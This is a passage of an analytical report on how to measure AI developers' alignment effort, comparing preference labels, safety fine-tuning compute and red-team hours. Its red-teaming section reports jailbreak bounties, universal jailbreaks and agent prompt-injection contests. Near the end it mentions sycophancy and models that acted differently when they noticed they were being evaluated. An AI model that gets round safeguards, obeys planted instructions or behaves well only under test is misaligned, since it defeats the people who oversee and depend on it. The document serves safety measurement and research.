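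Machine labeling shifts much of the cost from wages to computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, a 2026 study of Olmo 3's energy use, reports that the developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data for post-training, including preference data. That is nearly three times what Meta used to pre-train the largest Llama 2 model, though on a different type of chip.

The share of labels about safety has no steady trend. Harmlessness comparisons made up 27% of Anthropic's first data set and 57% of the one for *Constitutional AI*. Meta's researchers had about 0.1 million safety samples and 0.9 million helpfulness samples for an experiment on Llama 2. Safety data sets supplied 11,881 of Olmo 3 Think's 200,000 prompts, or 6%. In the pairs built from those prompts, as in the rest, the "better" response was the one from the larger model, and nobody checked that it was safer.

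### Diminishing returns

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, so each doubling of the data added about the same amount. A year later, Touvron and colleagues reported that accuracy had not levelled off after training on all their data. These findings are compatible because a logarithm never stops rising, although each further gain takes many more labels than the last.

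A higher score from the reward model does not always mean a better main model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this using a "gold" reward model in place of people, because the experiments needed so many labels. The researchers trained other reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised responses against these imperfect copies. Eventually the gold score fell while the copy's score kept rising, because the optimisation favoured responses that the copy scored too highly.

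*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the rule from this earlier work as

R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in true quality and d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting behaviour. (Precisely, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from. Quality peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and training beyond that point makes the model worse. The 2024 study found that the same curve fits methods that use no reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality.

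The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They concluded that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far training may move the model, measured as KL divergence. If K is too small, extra labels are wasted. If K is large enough, doubling the gain takes the fourth power of the original number of labels, so a developer who started with 1,000 would need a trillion.

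The exact shape of the curve is less certain than this suggests. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%. A straight line explained only 57.1%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. However, all the labels came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the experiment measured the general quality of responses. Human labels about rare, dangerous behaviour might follow a different curve.

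Training on more preference pairs can make a model worse. Olmo 3's developers tuned the size of the preference data set because they got better results when they stopped preference training early. A developer who uses fewer labels may therefore just have tuned the training well.

### What companies disclose

In 2022, OpenAI published the number of labelled prompts, the approximate number of contractors and how often they agreed. It has disclosed much less about its later models o3 and o4-mini. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives OpenAI zero for disclosure of its main sources of new human-generated data and the instructions it gave them. It also gives zero for disclosure of the workers' pay, location and protections, and of the sources and purpose of synthetic data. OpenAI's documentation mentions data from "human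 trainers" but doesn't say how much.

A company could have earned full marks on the index without revealing whether it had collected ten thousand preference labels or ten million. The index asks for the five largest sources of human-generated data by volume, and for the size of the whole training set in units such as tokens or images.

Open releases fill part of this gap, mostly for English. *compar:IA* (2026) describes human preference data for many other languages as scarce and mostly not public. It presents a French government website where the public can compare responses from two models without knowing which model wrote each one. The government publishes the conversations and votes under open licences.

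### Labels against the five tests

A sum of label counts may include the same labels more than once. HelpSteer3's comparisons went into the reward models for both Nemotron-Cascade and Nemotron 3 Nano, and Nvidia used HelpSteer3 data again for Nemotron-Cascade 2. Nvidia also reuses other post-training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia largely reused the safety data from Nemotron 3 Ultra for supervised fine-tuning, with some additions. An industry total would have to separate new labels from reused ones.

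Labels are a poor unit for comparing model generations because their meaning has changed. A crowdworker's choice in 2022 and an Olmo 3 preference pair from 2025 have the same format, but only the crowdworker's choice records what a person wanted. Counting human and machine labels separately would help, but it would not correct for differences in expertise, response length or how close the two responses in each pair were.

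*Public observability.* The number of labels is public for open models but not for at least some of the most important closed ones. Outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute from satellite images of a data centre, but labelling leaves no comparable physical trace.

Counting all 200,000 preference pairs in *Olmo 3* as alignment effort would be hard to defend, because *Olmo 3* explicitly uses preference training to improve capability. After this stage, the 32-billion-parameter Think model's score on a coding benchmark rose from 75.8 to 81.9, while its safety score rose only from 64.8 to 65.3.

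The best evidence that labels have a known relation to safety comes from Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues kept the helpfulness data fixed and trained versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of their safety data. As they added data, average safety scores rose substantially and average helpfulness stayed about the same, although the model more often refused harmless requests that looked dangerous. But the safety scores came from Meta's reward model, which was trained on the same kind of labels. The experiment also covered only one model and one set of labelling guidelines, so it can't be used to estimate how much safety labels add at other companies or in later years.

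The number of preference labels can be a poor guide to how well aligned a model becomes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a preference training stage that used 260,000 pairs on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Afterwards the model was more than twice as likely to show sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with users when it shouldn't. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs chosen by model size, so the way the developers produced the labels mattered as well as the number of labels.

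Safety scores can also rise without any new preference labels. When Olmo 3's developers extended the 32-billion-parameter Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. They used the same prompts, which covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, and scored the responses with automatic checkers and a judge model.

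## Compute spent on safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a model on examples of safe behaviour, or with rewards for it. It runs on the same kinds of chips as pre-training, and its compute is also measured in FLOPs. Dividing that compute by training compute therefore gives a percentage, unlike dividing a number of preference labels by FLOPs. Of the candidate units, this one is the closest in form to training compute. However, it is hard to decide which FLOPs count as safety training and what a small or large percentage would mean.

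### Estimating the FLOPs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. The arithmetic is the same as in pre-training, so C = 6ND applies, where D is the number of tokens in the examples multiplied by the number of passes through them.

Reinforcement learning costs more per token, because the model must write its own responses before it can learn from them. If it writes R responses with an average of T tokens each, the total is roughly

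C = RT(2N + 6N + 2J)

The first term covers writing the responses, which takes only forward passes. The second covers training on them, and the third covers a reward model or judge with J parameters that scores them. When a program checks the answers instead, J is zero. Some algorithms run additional models. Any response that the developer discards before training still takes 2N FLOP per token to generate.

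*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives enough detail to estimate the reinforcement learning compute for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. The training chips processed about 18.7 billion tokens during this stage. That comes to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOPs for training and 1.2 × 10^21 for generating the responses, not counting the judge or any discarded responses. The total is about 0.4% of the model's pre-training compute.

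The same stage looks more than twenty times as large when measured in GPU-hours. It took 95,900 GPU-hours, about 9% as many as pre-training, and 71% of those went to writing responses. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. *Olmo 3* describes a benchmark in which the chips writing responses reached about 1% of their peak arithmetic speed. The training chips sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for responses. Epoch AI assumes a smaller gap when it estimates costs for other models, with chips running at 15% to 35% of peak speed for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. A percentage of "compute" is hard to interpret here unless the developer says whether it counts operations or chip time.

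### InstructGPT in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues reported InstructGPT's compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | FLOPs | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.6% |

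Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment took little compute compared with pre-training. They also found that it improved the model's helpfulness to users more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

Training the reward model on human preferences took very little of this compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 analysis of post-training methods, estimates that training this 6-billion-parameter model took 2.4 × 10^18 FLOPs, counting one 2,048-token sequence for each of 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked up to nine responses per prompt, so the true figure could be nine times as high, but that would still be less than 0.01% of GPT-3's pre-training compute.

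OpenAI used some of the 60 petaflop/s-days to train on ordinary pre-training text. Reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several standard language tasks, and OpenAI added the text to limit the damage. A strict count of alignment compute would exclude this part, although OpenAI would not have needed it without the alignment training.

### What reinforcement learning is for now

In 2022 it was fairly reasonable to count all of InstructGPT's post-training as alignment, at least under a broad definition. Developers have since found that reinforcement learning also teaches models to solve hard math and programming problems, and they have expanded it mainly for that purpose. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as a second input to capability and fits a scaling law for how pre-training compute affects the results of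 later reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI and co-authors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter estimated that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. If both trends had continued, a reasoning stage that started at 1% of pre-training compute would have matched it in roughly seven to fourteen months. Reasoning compute cannot keep growing that fast once it becomes a large part of the budget.

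Few developers publish the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning. Estimates for DeepSeek's R1-Zero differ, with one at 3.75% of pre-training compute and another at one-fifth. Reinforcement learning took 17% of GPU-hours across the whole Olmo 3 project, including experiments but not data generation. The highest figure comes from a weaker source, the vendor blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026). It reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model.

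According to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so its models improved through post-training alone for 18 months. Post-training can therefore no longer be equated with alignment, because doing so would count almost all of OpenAI's model training in those 18 months as alignment work.

Reasoning training takes a lot of compute partly because the model learns little from each token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers an agent that writes a million tokens while attempting a hard task and then learns only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. It estimates that such training yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. Refusal training can take much less compute, since a model may accept or refuse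 a dangerous request within a few hundred tokens and a judge can score the response immediately. A developer's split between reasoning and safety compute therefore depends on task length as well as priorities.

### Isolating the safety part

Some open developers publish what went into each stage of post-training. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is unusually helpful because it counts tokens by category. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion to process each token, so N is 33 billion. Pre-training used 8.2 trillion tokens, which gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOPs.

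The supervised fine-tuning data contain about 9 million examples and 60.6 billion tokens. Safety makes up 0.9% of the examples but only 0.14% of the tokens, or about 80 million. The average safety example is about 1,000 tokens long, while the average mathematics example in the main fine-tuning stage is about 23,000. A reader who had only the number of examples would overestimate safety's share of the compute more than sixfold. One pass through the safety tokens takes

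C = 6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^7) = 1.6 × 10^19 FLOPs

which is about one hundred-thousandth of pre-training compute. SK Telecom pre-trained the model on 512 chips for about 70 days. At the same average speed, those chips would have finished the safety examples in about a minute.

SK Telecom's totals leave roughly 0.3 trillion tokens for all of post-training, enough for about five passes through the fine-tuning data, so the model may have made several. Outsiders can only guess how much safety compute reinforcement learning adds, because SK Telecom does not give the proportion of prompts about safety. If a quarter of the 100,000 or so prompts were about safety, with 16 responses each (the number SK Telecom used) and 1,000 tokens per response, this would take another 1.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, excluding the judge. Together with five passes of supervised training, the total would be about 0.01% of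 pre-training compute.

The estimate leaves out the compute that a teacher model used to write the safety examples, and any training runs that SK Telecom tried and abandoned. Those runs could have used more compute than the final one. In the Olmo 3 project, experiments took over 90% of the GPU-hours at every stage of post-training, compared with 68.5% for pre-training.

Most other open mixtures count examples or prompts instead of tokens. The table includes *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese-language models.

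| Model and stage | Safety examples | Share of examples in that stage |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2, supervised fine-tuning | 82,860 | 0.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, supervised fine-tuning | 86,224 | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, preference training | 11,881 | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, reinforcement learning | No safety category | – |
| Tucano 2 Instruct, preference training | 8,275 in subsets labelled "harmful" | 29% |

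These shares vary too much to suggest a typical value that an outsider could apply to a closed model. They also depend on how the developer arranges its training, because the same safety examples make up a larger share of a short, separate stage than of a large stage that mixes them with other data.

### FLOPs and behaviour

The main objection to this unit is that the FLOPs a developer uses for safety training are a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour changes. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on a safety dataset of 40,000 examples and on subsets of it. A selected subset of 700 examples made the models about as safe as the full set did. Two other selection methods needed 5,616 and 21,566 examples for similar results. If the examples were of similar length, training on the 700 took less than 2% of the compute needed for the full set, not counting the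 compute used to select them.

How the data is prepared also matters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an existing safety dataset and, separately, on a refined version of it. On one test, the model gave harmful responses 17.1% of the time after training on the original dataset and 4.8% after training on the refined one. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning produced higher safety scores than supervised training on the same dataset in nearly every category. This could be an argument for using more compute, since reinforcement learning usually uses more, but the difference in method could also explain the result.

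A much smaller model shows how little training can be enough. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with about a billion parameters. Before safety training, it behaved safely on 1% to 3% of 218 test prompts. The final version, whose safety training included about 1,500 examples of refusals, behaved safely on 97.2%.

The stages of Olmo 3 show the same mismatch. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 64.8 for safety after supervised fine-tuning. To make the Instruct version, the developers gave a shared model at that stage another 647 GPU-hours of supervised training, after which it scored 92.1. Preference training then lowered its score to 88.9. The Think version's reinforcement learning took well over a hundred times as many GPU-hours as Instruct's supervised training, but its score reached only 83.6, even after the developers extended the run. The two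 versions are not perfectly comparable, because Instruct answers without long reasoning.

Later training can undo much of a model's safety training. In *Safety Tax* (2025), a model's score for harmful behaviour rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after it was trained to reason. Further safety training lowered the score but also weakened the model's reasoning. Later training can do this damage even when its data contains nothing harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the problem using 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a scientific context.

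A running total of safety compute is misleading when later training weakens earlier safety training. Suppose a developer trains a model to be safe, weakens that training while improving the model's reasoning, and then repeats the safety training. The total has doubled, but the model may be no safer than it was after the first round. A rival that trained for reasoning first would record half as much safety compute for the same result.

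These studies mostly measure whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, which may be easy to teach. Preventing deception in an agent that works alone for days might take much more training, and then the amount of compute could be informative, but these studies do not test that. They do show that, at least for refusals, a tiny safety share is weak evidence of neglect. They also give a reason to doubt that behaviour taught with so little compute will last.

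### When safety data enters pre-training

Safety training that comes only after pre-training may change how a model behaves without changing the underlying model much. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites this possibility as a reason to start earlier. The most common existing remedy is to filter harmful text out of the pre-training data, and another is to have a model rewrite it in a safer form. *Beyond Safe Data* adds a third, which is to insert short reflections about safety at regular intervals in the pre-training text.

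Compute has to be counted separately for each remedy. Filtering uses compute to classify documents, but none of the remaining text that the model trains on is specifically about safety. Rewriting uses compute to produce new text, from which the model still learns language and facts. Inserted reflections are easier to count because their tokens can be added up. The same is true of the synthetic documents that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds to an existing training mix.

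Counting these tokens would greatly change the totals. If reflections had made up 1% of A.X K2's pre-training text, they would have taken 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, about a thousand times as much as one pass through its safety fine-tuning examples. Nobody would expect the model to become a thousand times safer, but a company that moved its safety work into pre-training would appear to have increased its effort a thousandfold.

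Developers are also using post-training data in earlier stages of training. *Olmo 3* describes a mid-training stage, between pre-training and post-training, that included 1.1 billion tokens of instruction data from Tülu 3, an earlier post-training collection. The developers also took safety prompts from Tülu 3 for fine-tuning, so the mid-training data probably contained some safety examples counted as instruction data.

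Even a run devoted to alignment can be hard to classify. Most of the models in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) went through a mid-training stage of 600 million tokens. Half were synthetic text made for the alignment method, and half were formal logic from the pre-training data, which the researchers included to keep training stable and prevent forgetting. The alignment compute could reasonably be counted as 300 million tokens' worth, or as 600 million if the formal logic is included.

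In fine-tuning, the Manacá developers held the safety data fixed at 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful responses, and varied the proportion of general data from 10% to 60%. If those proportions refer to examples, the whole mixture grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500. Counting the full run as safety compute would then more than double the recorded amount, even though no safety examples were added.

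*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests whether safety taught before post-training persists after fine-tuning on 9,000 records with no safety examples. Such tests are more direct evidence of whether early safety training works than token counts are.

### Whether a shared unit is enough

FLOPs used for safety fine-tuning can be added as easily as any others, and no other candidate unit is easier to add. The total can still combine very different things, such as a million tokens of refusals and a million-token attempt at one hard task.

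Public evidence on the share of compute spent on safety fine-tuning is poor. Estimating it requires token counts by category for every stage, and even SK Telecom, which publishes them for supervised fine-tuning, omits the proportions for reinforcement learning.

Compute is harder to attribute to safety when developers mix their training data, which they have technical reasons to do. SK Telecom found that reinforcement learning on one capability at a time often made the model exploit that capability's rewards and get worse at other things, so it trained several together. Olmo 3's safety score rose even though its reinforcement learning had no safety category, so a count by category would record no safety compute for that improvement.

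The main weakness of FLOPs as a unit for safety fine-tuning is their unclear relation to safety. For pre-training, Hoffmann and colleagues could work out the best use of a given compute budget and predict the result. The safety studies show large changes from tiny datasets and large differences between runs of similar size, but they provide no curve that would let a developer predict how much safer a model becomes with ten times the FLOPs.

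Measuring safety fine-tuning in the same unit as training makes model generations harder to compare, because under C = 6ND the compute needed to process one safety example rises with the size of the model. If a developer reused the same 80 million safety tokens on a model ten times as large, its safety compute would rise tenfold without anyone writing a new example. Nvidia already reuses much of its safety data from one model to the next. Safety compute would then tend to rise with training compute simply because both figures include the number of parameters.

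Dividing safety fine-tuning compute by pre-training compute cancels out the model's size, but for supervised fine-tuning it leaves only the ratio of safety tokens to pre-training tokens. That ratio falls whenever a developer pre-trains on more text, even if the safety training works just as well.

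## Hours of red-teaming

A *red-team hour* is one hour of red-teaming by one person. Counting these hours avoids one problem with measuring safety fine-tuning in FLOPs, which is that the count rises with model size even when the effort doesn't. The total is also easy to understand, and Anthropic has put "Thousands of Hours of Red Teaming" in the title of a paper.

People often confuse total hours with *attempts*, the number of individual attacks testers try, and *time-to-fault*, how long testers need to find a serious fault. Hours and attempts are inputs, while time-to-fault is an outcome because it depends on how well the model resists attack.

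Suppose ten testers each spend 100 hours on a model. Together they make 50,000 attempts, and one tester finds the only serious fault after 40 hours. The company could truthfully report 1,000 hours, 50,000 attempts or 40 hours. If it hired twice as many testers for its next model, the first two figures would double, but the third should rise only if the new model was harder to break.

### Published effort

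The most carefully estimated total comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They tested classifiers meant to stop an Anthropic model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Of the 405 people they invited, about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. None of the 113 reports the testers submitted answered all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

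Nobody timed the testers directly, so Sharma and colleagues estimated their hours from usage logs. They divided the logs into short blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each tester was active, and calibrated the result against hours that testers reported in a paid survey. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high. The interval is narrower than Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5's training compute, but Anthropic had the usage logs, and an outsider would have had no data for such an estimate.

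In February 2025 Anthropic also held a week-long public challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams won bounties, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Public contests to attack AI agents have produced the largest numbers of red-teaming attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one sponsored by several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Over about a month, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. A later contest tested whether agents would obey instructions planted in the material they were reading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin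 and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

Few reports give both hours and attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers attacked a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers about 198,000 times in an estimated 1,736 hours. That rate of nearly two attempts a minute suggests that at least some testers had software to help them.

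| Published | What people tested | Reported effort | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic's prototype classifiers | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | Sharma and colleagues |
| 2025 | Anthropic's public demo | Over 300,000 chats | Four winning teams, one with a universal jailbreak | HackerOne |
| 2025 | Agents built on 22 models | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
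| 2026 | Agents built on 13 models | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes | Dziemian and colleagues |
| 2026 | Anthropic's production classifiers | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | One serious fault | Cunningham and colleagues |

Attempts are no more standardised than hours. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and only then decide whether to submit it for judging. Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The organisers have repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but they planned new scenarios and models for each round. A rise in attempts between rounds might only mean that the prizes had attracted more people.

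### Time-to-fault

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares time-to-fault for two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's staff looked for universal jailbreaks that would get the systems to answer questions about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the second required a new attack and took over 7 hours, about 40 times as much expert effort.

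The 7 hours are good news because they measure how long the expert took to succeed. If the institute had booked 7 hours of testing for the second system and 10 minutes for the first, the same numbers would only show that it had tested the second one for longer. Company totals are usually closer to a count of hours booked. A company that doubles its testing budget gets twice as many hours whether or not its safeguards have improved. If the testers' skill, their access and the definition of a serious fault stay the same, then, luck aside, time-to-fault rises only when faults become harder to find.

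It is hard to keep all of these constant. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company let government testers see its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks and find faults faster. A company's time-to-fault could therefore fall because it became more open with its testers, even if its safeguards got no worse.

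The institute's comparison also covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company could make its safeguards look 30 times as strong by publishing only the first figure. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and some recent systems could be jailbroken with basic methods that anyone could look up.

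Cunningham and colleagues compare four of Anthropic's classifier systems. They count a fault as serious if an attack gets answers to more than five of eight test questions and each answer is at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Classifier system | Attempts | Serious faults | Faults per 100,000 attempts | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 27 hours, the average for four universal jailbreaks |
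| Single classifier that reads requests and responses together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 100 hours, for one universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 33 hours, the average for serious faults |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 hours, for the only serious fault |

The fault rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last, but the discovery times show no such trend. They are averages for different kinds of fault, and two of them are based on a single case. The 30-hour figure covers only the successful tester's time. Dividing all testers' hours by the number of faults gives 1,736 hours per fault for the production version. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to the risk from one skilled attacker, and the 1,736-hour figure to planning a testing budget.

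Even the fault rates are uncertain because serious faults are rare. If the production version were no better than the two-stage version, and faults occurred at random, 198,000 attempts would produce one fault or none about 48% of the time. With the previous generation's fault rate, the chance would be about 12%. One fault is therefore too few to show that the production version is the strongest of the four, though it may well be.

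When testers find no faults, the hours only give a lower limit on time-to-fault. Sharma and colleagues' testers went 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, a run that long would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the average gap were shorter than about 1,575 hours. Yet someone found one during the week of Anthropic's public challenge. The defences in the two tests may not have been equally strong, since the prototype was strict enough to refuse about 44% of ordinary traffic. The public challenge also brought in different people, and a fault that one group would almost never find may be fairly easy for another.

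### What doubling the hours adds

Testers tend to find the easy faults first, so each further hour finds less. A simple model of this is

F = N(1 − e^(−h/T))

where F is the expected number of faults found after h hours, N is the number there are to find, and T is the average number of testing hours it takes to find any particular one. Take an invented model with 50 easy faults, for which T is 100 hours, and 50 hard ones, for which T is 10,000 hours.

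| Total hours | Easy faults found | Hard faults found | Expected wait for the next fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 220 hours |
| 2,000 | 50 | 9 | 244 hours |
| 4,000 | 50 | 16 | 298 hours |

Red-teamers find about 55 faults in the first 1,000 hours but only four more in the next 1,000. After 4,000 hours, a third of the faults remain. The total number of hours doesn't show this. The wait for the next fault is more useful, because its rise from 2 hours to 220 shows that the easy faults are gone. But it doesn't show how many hard ones remain, since the wait is the same for 50 faults that each take 10,000 hours to find as for 5 that each take 1,000.

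Real contests do not always show a falling rate. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. But they counted successes, and testers can exploit the same weakness many times. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, and one template, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes can therefore keep rising steadily after testers have stopped finding new weaknesses.

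### When software does the testing

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early, with an automated system. The company compared the system's results with those from bounties held between 20 April and 11 September 2026, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. Across the 24 pairings of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

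This is strong evidence that software can now do at least some red-teaming better than a large group of motivated people. However, the comparison covers only one kind of misuse, and Anthropic judged its own system. It also compares the best attack on each question, so it doesn't show which side found more distinct faults. Nor do the times measure effort, because a bounty can stay open for weeks while participants work for an hour or two in the evenings, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of chips its system used during those 24 to 48 hours.

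An hour of automated testing could mean several things. If an engineer spends two hours setting up 1,000 copies of an attack program, which then run for a day, the company could report 2 hours of staff time, 24 hours of testing or 24,000 program-hours. Continuous testing makes the total even less meaningful, because a single program can repeat the same few attacks all year and add 8,760 hours, nearly twice the estimate for Sharma and colleagues' 183 testers.

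Chip time is a better measure of this work. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 40% of the A100 time Meta took to pre-train the largest Llama 2 model. Using the European Commission's example values for the A100, it comes to about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run. The true number is probably lower, because chips generating text run well below the speed those values imply.

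A GPU-hour of testing can find more faults as attack software improves. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested its safeguards with its newest automated attackers. If the new attackers needed half as much compute to find the same faults, OpenAI could halve its GPU-hours without testing any less thoroughly.

Time-to-fault could remain more useful than hours as red-teaming is automated. A company could keep one version of its attack software and measure how much compute it needs to defeat each new generation of safeguards. Anthropic's comparison tested three generations of classifiers on the same questions, so it could have produced these measurements, but Anthropic published only how often the software succeeded. A company would also need to run its newest attack software alongside the old version, since safeguards could improve against familiar attacks while remaining weak against new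 ones.

### Red-team hours against the five tests

Hours are easy to add up, but the total counts every hour equally, regardless of the participant's skill. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers identified five attack templates that worked across several scenarios, and for four of these a single person had contributed every example. Participants can also spend hours on the wrong target. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in how the organisers graded answers, so some of the 4,720 hours tested the grading more than the classifiers.

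An hour of red-teaming isn't equivalent from one generation of models to the next, because testers learn from earlier attacks and some already use other models to help them write new ones. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the two-stage version, none of the bounty participants found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found one with the help of automated tools. An hour of those experts' work is hardly comparable to an hour of an unaided volunteer's work in 2023.

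*Public observability* is poor because testing, like labelling, leaves no physical trace. Public contests are an exception, but they cover only part of the testing that companies do.

Hours of red-teaming have no known relation to safety, because finding a fault makes a model safer only if the developer then fixes it. Time-to-fault is much more clearly related to safety, since an attacker who needs 7 hours of expert work will succeed less often than one who needs 10 minutes. It also does not appear to rise simply because a model is more capable. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

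The main weakness of red-team hours as a measure of alignment effort is attribution. Companies can easily attribute the hours to safety, but most of the published hours went to testing resistance to misuse, not the model's aims. The agent contests come closer to alignment, because a hijacked agent stops doing what its user wants, but an outside attacker still causes the failure. Companies do some red-teaming that is directly about alignment. Anthropic reports that it has tested its alignment arguments using deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended", but gives no hours for this work.

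Time-to-fault would also be harder to interpret for alignment than for safeguards. A model that resists weeks of expert attempts to get weapons advice probably has strong safeguards, but if experts spend as long without catching it deceiving anyone, it may be honest or it may behave well only when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute has already seen a few cases in which models noticed they were under evaluation and acted differently.

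## Evaluation coverage

*Evaluation coverage* is the share of what needs testing that a developer has tested. An evaluation is any organised test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-team hours don't measure coverage, because a developer can spend thousands of them on one kind of misuse and never check for anything else. Outsiders learn very little from a reported coverage of 90% unless they know what the developer counted as needing testing.

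### Four denominators

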